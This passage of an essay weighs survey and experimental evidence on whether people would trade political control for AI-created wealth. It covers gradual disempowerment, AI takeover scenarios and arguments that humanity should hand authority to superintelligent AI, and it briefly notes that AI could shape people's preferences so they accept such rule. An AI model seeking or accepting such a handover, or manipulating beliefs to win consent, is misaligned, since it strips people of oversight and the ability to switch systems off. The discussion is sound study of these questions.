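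Support for restraint was weaker when it meant giving up national control. Most people (83%) favoured slowing the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can, until its risks are better understood. But only 49% preferred international coordination to the United States keeping full control of its own AI, while 41% preferred full US control. Those who preferred US control were guarding it against other countries rather than against machines.

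The Pew Research Center, which has no policy to promote, has asked about control more directly. In a 2025 survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, a majority of Americans said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Pew's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that a majority feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Unease has not faded since. Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

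People who want "more control" over AI could mean personal control, such as being able to switch off a chatbot or keep their data private, or political control, such as a vote on how governments use AI. Concerns about data security and distrust of government and companies also give many people practical reasons to want control. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

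The same is true of businesses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) describes research in which 86% of business owners and executives agreed that full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority. But 56% worried that competitors would benefit from models trained on their data, which is a commercial reason to want control.

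The think tank also reports that voters worry more about AI disrupting the economy than about AI escaping human control. But many feared for their jobs when they answered, and the conjoint experiments suggest that people might rank control higher if their income were secure.

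## What do the findings predict for a world made rich by AI?

Writers on AI disagree about what would happen if machines made everyone rich but most people lost their say. Some expect that people wouldn't mind as long as they were comfortable. Others think the comfort wouldn't last, or that people wouldn't want it without a say, and some expect people to hand over control willingly. These predictions depend partly on assumptions about how people behave, which the experiments can help test.

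### Would being rich be enough?

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that a few people will capture all the wealth AI creates. Even if they did, he writes in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, "you'll be fine", because some of them would give enough away. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged 10% of his wealth to charity, so in Alexander's worst case you would own a moon in a galaxy that belongs to Amodei.

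Alexander calculates in *Open Thread 415* that if total wealth grew 100-fold, redistributing 1% of it would keep people without savings as well off as they are now. If it grew a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

He was writing about wealth rather than political control. To predict that people would accept being rich but powerless, his argument needs a third premise:

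1. Those in charge will share enough to keep everyone comfortable.
2. Comfortable people won't much mind that others have far more.
3. They won't much mind having no say either.

The dictator game gives the first premise some support, because players gave away far more than 1% on average even though the other person couldn't refuse. But they were dividing small sums, and many gave nothing. Sharing 1% after 100-fold growth would also leave people no richer than today, and making everyone ten times richer would require sharing 10%. *On Owning Galaxies* raises a more basic doubt about whether property rights would survive superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). If they didn't, neither savings nor a billionaire's pledge would protect anyone.

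The second premise fits the evidence badly. Responders in the ultimatum game reject low offers from strangers, and Qataris who thought their state distributed benefits unfairly were less satisfied regardless of how well off they were. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander suggests that rich and poor might settle on different planets and never meet. Separation might make inequality easier to bear, but players in the laboratory resent unequal offers even from proposers they never meet. The Silicon Valley residents Alexander makes fun of are also weak evidence against him, because they are already well off and still dread ending up no richer than that.

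The conjoint experiments count against the third premise, because about three quarters of people preferred the society with elections when both societies were equally rich. Alexander doesn't rely on this premise. He thinks it quite likely that voters would tax away the fortunes of "immortal unemployed plutocrats", which they could do only if their votes still counted.

### Why the comfort might not last

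Russell expected comfortable people to pursue power, which would make an arrangement like this unstable. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) see the danger coming from governments and companies instead. They argue that these institutions invest in ordinary people because they need workers. Once AI does the work, that incentive disappears, and most people could lose their power gradually or suddenly. Even the best case Laine describes is like a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, where everyone lives well but people without capital can't affect the wider world.

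*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose their influence over institutions without any AI rebelling or anyone asking for the public's consent. People have that influence partly because they vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces people in one role after another, the paper argues, institutions have less need to serve them, and votes and purchases lose force too. Organisations that keep people involved lose out to competitors that don't.

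The experiments support the idea that people are treated better when others need their cooperation. Proposers offered much less when the responder had no veto, though some generosity remained. The Gulf monarchies have also been generous to their citizens for decades while hardly needing their work or taxes. This counts against Drago and Laine's comparison of AI wealth with the oil and minerals that let governments neglect their people. But Gulf rulers may be generous partly because they fear unrest, and they would have less to fear if AI made unrest easy to suppress. Norway shares its oil money widely, but it was a democracy before it found the oil.

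If Drago and Laine are right, people have a strong instrumental reason to refuse powerlessness, even if they don't value control for its own sake, but they may not recognise that reason in time.

### Would people hand over control willingly?

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about this. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted Amodei as saying that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical" cases. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

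Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its story. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders support the original report.

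These public statements are a poor guide to what anyone privately expects. The companies compete with each other, and Mills reports that some AI leaders fear talk of handing over decisions will feed a backlash. The speakers were also arguing mostly about what people ought to do. Amodei's distinction still matters for predicting behaviour, because people who let AI govern give up the choice of where to go, which they keep when they let a car drive itself. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decide worse, which amounts to accepting worse results to keep control.

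Other people openly defend a handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning it had the goals they wanted, he would rather let it choose humanity's direction. The scenario *AI 2040*, by researchers concerned with AI safety, ends with a world where AI is far more capable than people. One of its authors writes in *AI 2040 Plan A* that by then "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs".

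Most people will willingly let AI decide only if three conditions hold. AI must decide better than people, people must believe that it does, and those who believe it must prefer to let it decide. The experiments can't test the first condition for superintelligence. The second and third often hold for limited tasks. About half of the participants in the pricing experiment handed over the decision completely. But far more used the algorithm when they could overrule it, and few players in the chip-trading game preferred the AI whose moves they couldn't veto.

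The third premise looks weaker when applied to government. British respondents who read about the benefits of AI in public services trusted the government more but felt less in control. People might also hand power to an AI they don't much trust, just to keep that power from their opponents. Americans were more willing to let AI set interest rates when they associated the head of the central bank with the other party.

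Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says many people in the AI industry expect a handover because they share an intuition that it is inevitable, not because they believe it is good. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he urged his audience to reject that consensus. If the wider public came to share the intuition, Laurin and colleagues' findings suggest that some people would start to approve of the handover because they thought they couldn't avoid it.

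### What people say about such a future

In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed about 2,000 Americans on the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 65% opposed a world without work. Teslo concludes that people are rejecting AI "gone right".

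That is probably true of many respondents, but they gave up nothing by rejecting a future in a poll. Some may also have doubted that AI would treat them well if it ran the world, whatever its makers intend. And people can want humans to decide without wanting a say themselves. A world run by five executives would meet the literal demand of the 68% but leave nearly all of them powerless.

Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they wanted the gains shared broadly and equally. This fits the results of the ultimatum game, and suggests that the generosity Alexander expects from the very rich might keep people comfortable without seeming fair to them.

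People do see the appeal of abundance, which was among the top reasons for developing advanced AI in a survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The top reasons against developing it were extinction, people becoming enfeebled, and concentrated power. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its respondents rated reasons without having to trade wealth against control.

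An earlier Blue Rose survey led with the 69% of respondents who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and gave less prominence to an almost even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, attacks this emphasis and calls superintelligent AI a "science-fiction hypothetical". The complaint about emphasis is reasonable, but the one about science fiction is weaker now that many people building AI consider superintelligence imminent, though respondents may still find it hard to picture.

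### Disliking, refusing and resisting

People can dislike an arrangement and still agree to it, and they can refuse it and still be unable to stop it. Let e be what having a say is worth to a person, in pounds a year, and suppose she would be equally rich with or without it. Then:

- she dislikes losing her say if e > 0
- she refuses when asked if e > L, where L is what she expects to lose by refusing
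- she joins a protest, if she cares only about the result, when p × e > c, where p is how much her joining raises the chance of success and c is what she expects it to cost her.

In a referendum, L is whatever she thinks the country would lose by voting no, which may be nothing. If the government makes each person an individual offer, L could be her whole income. If having a say is worth £30,000 a year to her, and joining a protest raises its chance of success by one in a million, joining is worth 3 pence a year to her. Almost any risk of losing her income outweighs that. People who protest anyway, as East Germans did, must be moved by something else, such as anger, duty or the sight of their neighbours in the street.

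The table gives the most likely outcome for several versions of the future. The rows can combine. For example, a few people might take control gradually while leaving everyone personal freedom.

| Version of the future | Would people dislike it? | Would they refuse if asked? | Could they resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They could be just as rich with elections | Most would, where people value elections | Most would, unless they think elections threaten the wealth | Mainly by voting against it while they still can |
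| They get the wealth only if they give up elections | Many would, especially once rich | Many would accept, particularly the poor | Yes, by turning down the offer |
| They lose the vote but keep personal freedom | Fewer than if they lost both | Fewer than if they lost both | More easily, because they can still organise |
| A few people hold control | More would if the terms seem greedy | More would if they distrust those people | Only if those in charge still need them |
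| AI systems hold control | Opinion would be divided | It depends who would rule otherwise | Only if people can still switch the systems off |
| The loss is sudden | Strongly at first, less once it looks permanent | Most likely while the outcome is in doubt | Best in the early days |
| The loss is gradual | Perhaps little at each step | Nobody may ask them | Less with every step |
| They inherit the loss | Least | Least | With difficulty, having no institutions to use |
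| They have a voice but no power | Less at first, perhaps more later | Fewer would | No better than without a voice |

People who are poor when they get such an offer may sell control cheaply. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* gives a real example. After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and largely sold them for little money, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The sellers were poor and each had almost no influence as a shareholder, so they weren't knowingly selling control of the economy, but people might sell their votes in the same way.

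Whether personal freedom would satisfy people depends partly on what they mind about being ruled. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives for themselves, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer shapes civilisation. Someone who keeps her freedom under AI rule suffers only disenfranchisement. The studies of interference aversion and of the desire for power suggest that many people care more about running their own lives than about influencing others, so an AI that ruled without interfering in people's lives might meet little resistance.

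However, Bales also describes domination, or illegitimate power over people, which on some accounts exists even if a ruler never uses that power. When participants in the laboratory gave up control, the other player or the computer made the decision for them, so the experiments can't show how much people mind a ruler who could interfere at any time but leaves them alone.

People would probably judge human rulers more harshly than machines for keeping too much, since people refuse low offers far more often when the person making the offer could have been fairer. Most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants also preferred to have an algorithm rather than a person divide money. But the British experiment suggests that people would feel powerless under an AI whose decisions they couldn't challenge.

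Drago and Laine allow for either a sudden or a gradual loss of power, while Kulveit and colleagues expect a gradual one. A gradual loss might never give the public a clear chance to refuse, since companies can replace their managers with AI, and ministries can stop training human experts, without a public vote. If resentment did build up, it might come too late to change anything. People born into the arrangement would probably mind least, because they would never have had a say to lose.

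AI could also make consultation very easy, because it could interview every citizen before every decision. But the AI interviews in Fulay and colleagues' experiment didn't make people significantly more willing to abide by decisions that went against them. Bales notes that AI might also shape people's beliefs and preferences directly. If it did, people might accept an arrangement they would otherwise have rejected, and their acceptance would be weak evidence of what they had wanted before.

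### Can small experiments predict such a large change?

The experiments used small stakes, and people might behave differently when their whole livelihood depends on the choice. The evidence on larger stakes is mixed, since people valued control more as the stakes rose but refused unfair offers less often. So we can't apply the laboratory percentages directly to choices about a fortune.

The size of the preference matters less, though, if people would be rich either way, because even a weak preference should then lead them to vote to keep their say. The small-stakes objection is much more serious for predictions about who would give up wealth, or risk losing it, for control.

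Most sessions also lasted an hour or two, too short for people to get used to an arrangement or grow tired of it. The longer-term evidence comes from less controlled settings. After ten years, many business owners were still earning less than they could have as employees, so a taste for independence can last in people who choose it. Two decades after communism ended, older East Germans reacted less badly to being controlled than West Germans did, so people can also get used to having less control. People's reactions to a long loss of control might therefore differ more than short experiments can show.

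No experiment has tested the levels of wealth that these writers imagine. The highest incomes in the eight-country study were 2.8 times the national average, whereas Alexander discusses growth of 100-fold or more. How much people that rich would want in exchange for giving up elections depends on whether there is a limit to the satisfaction money can bring. Luxuries probably do lose their appeal, but *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that resources could also buy more years of life, perhaps in proportion to how much a person owns. If so, rulers might always be able to offer something people value more than a vote. It would also make inequality harder to accept, because poorer people would die sooner.

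The most serious gap is that nobody has run an experiment on permanent loss of control, and no researcher ethically could. Participants who delegate a decision keep all their other rights, so researchers might underestimate how much people would mind a real loss. They might also overestimate resistance, if people rationalise what they can't change. The field studies of rationalisation don't fill the gap, because voters and officials could reverse the bans, and a presidency ends.

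Permanence also adds an instrumental reason to keep control, which experiments on intrinsic value deliberately exclude. If there is a chance q each year that those in charge turn against the people who depend on them, the chance that it happens within T years is

1 − (1 − q)^T.

A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 51% over 70 years. People who had given up control for good could not vote their rulers out and perhaps repair the damage. Someone who would happily let a stranger pick her lottery ticket therefore still has a good reason to refuse to give up control permanently, provided she thinks that far ahead.
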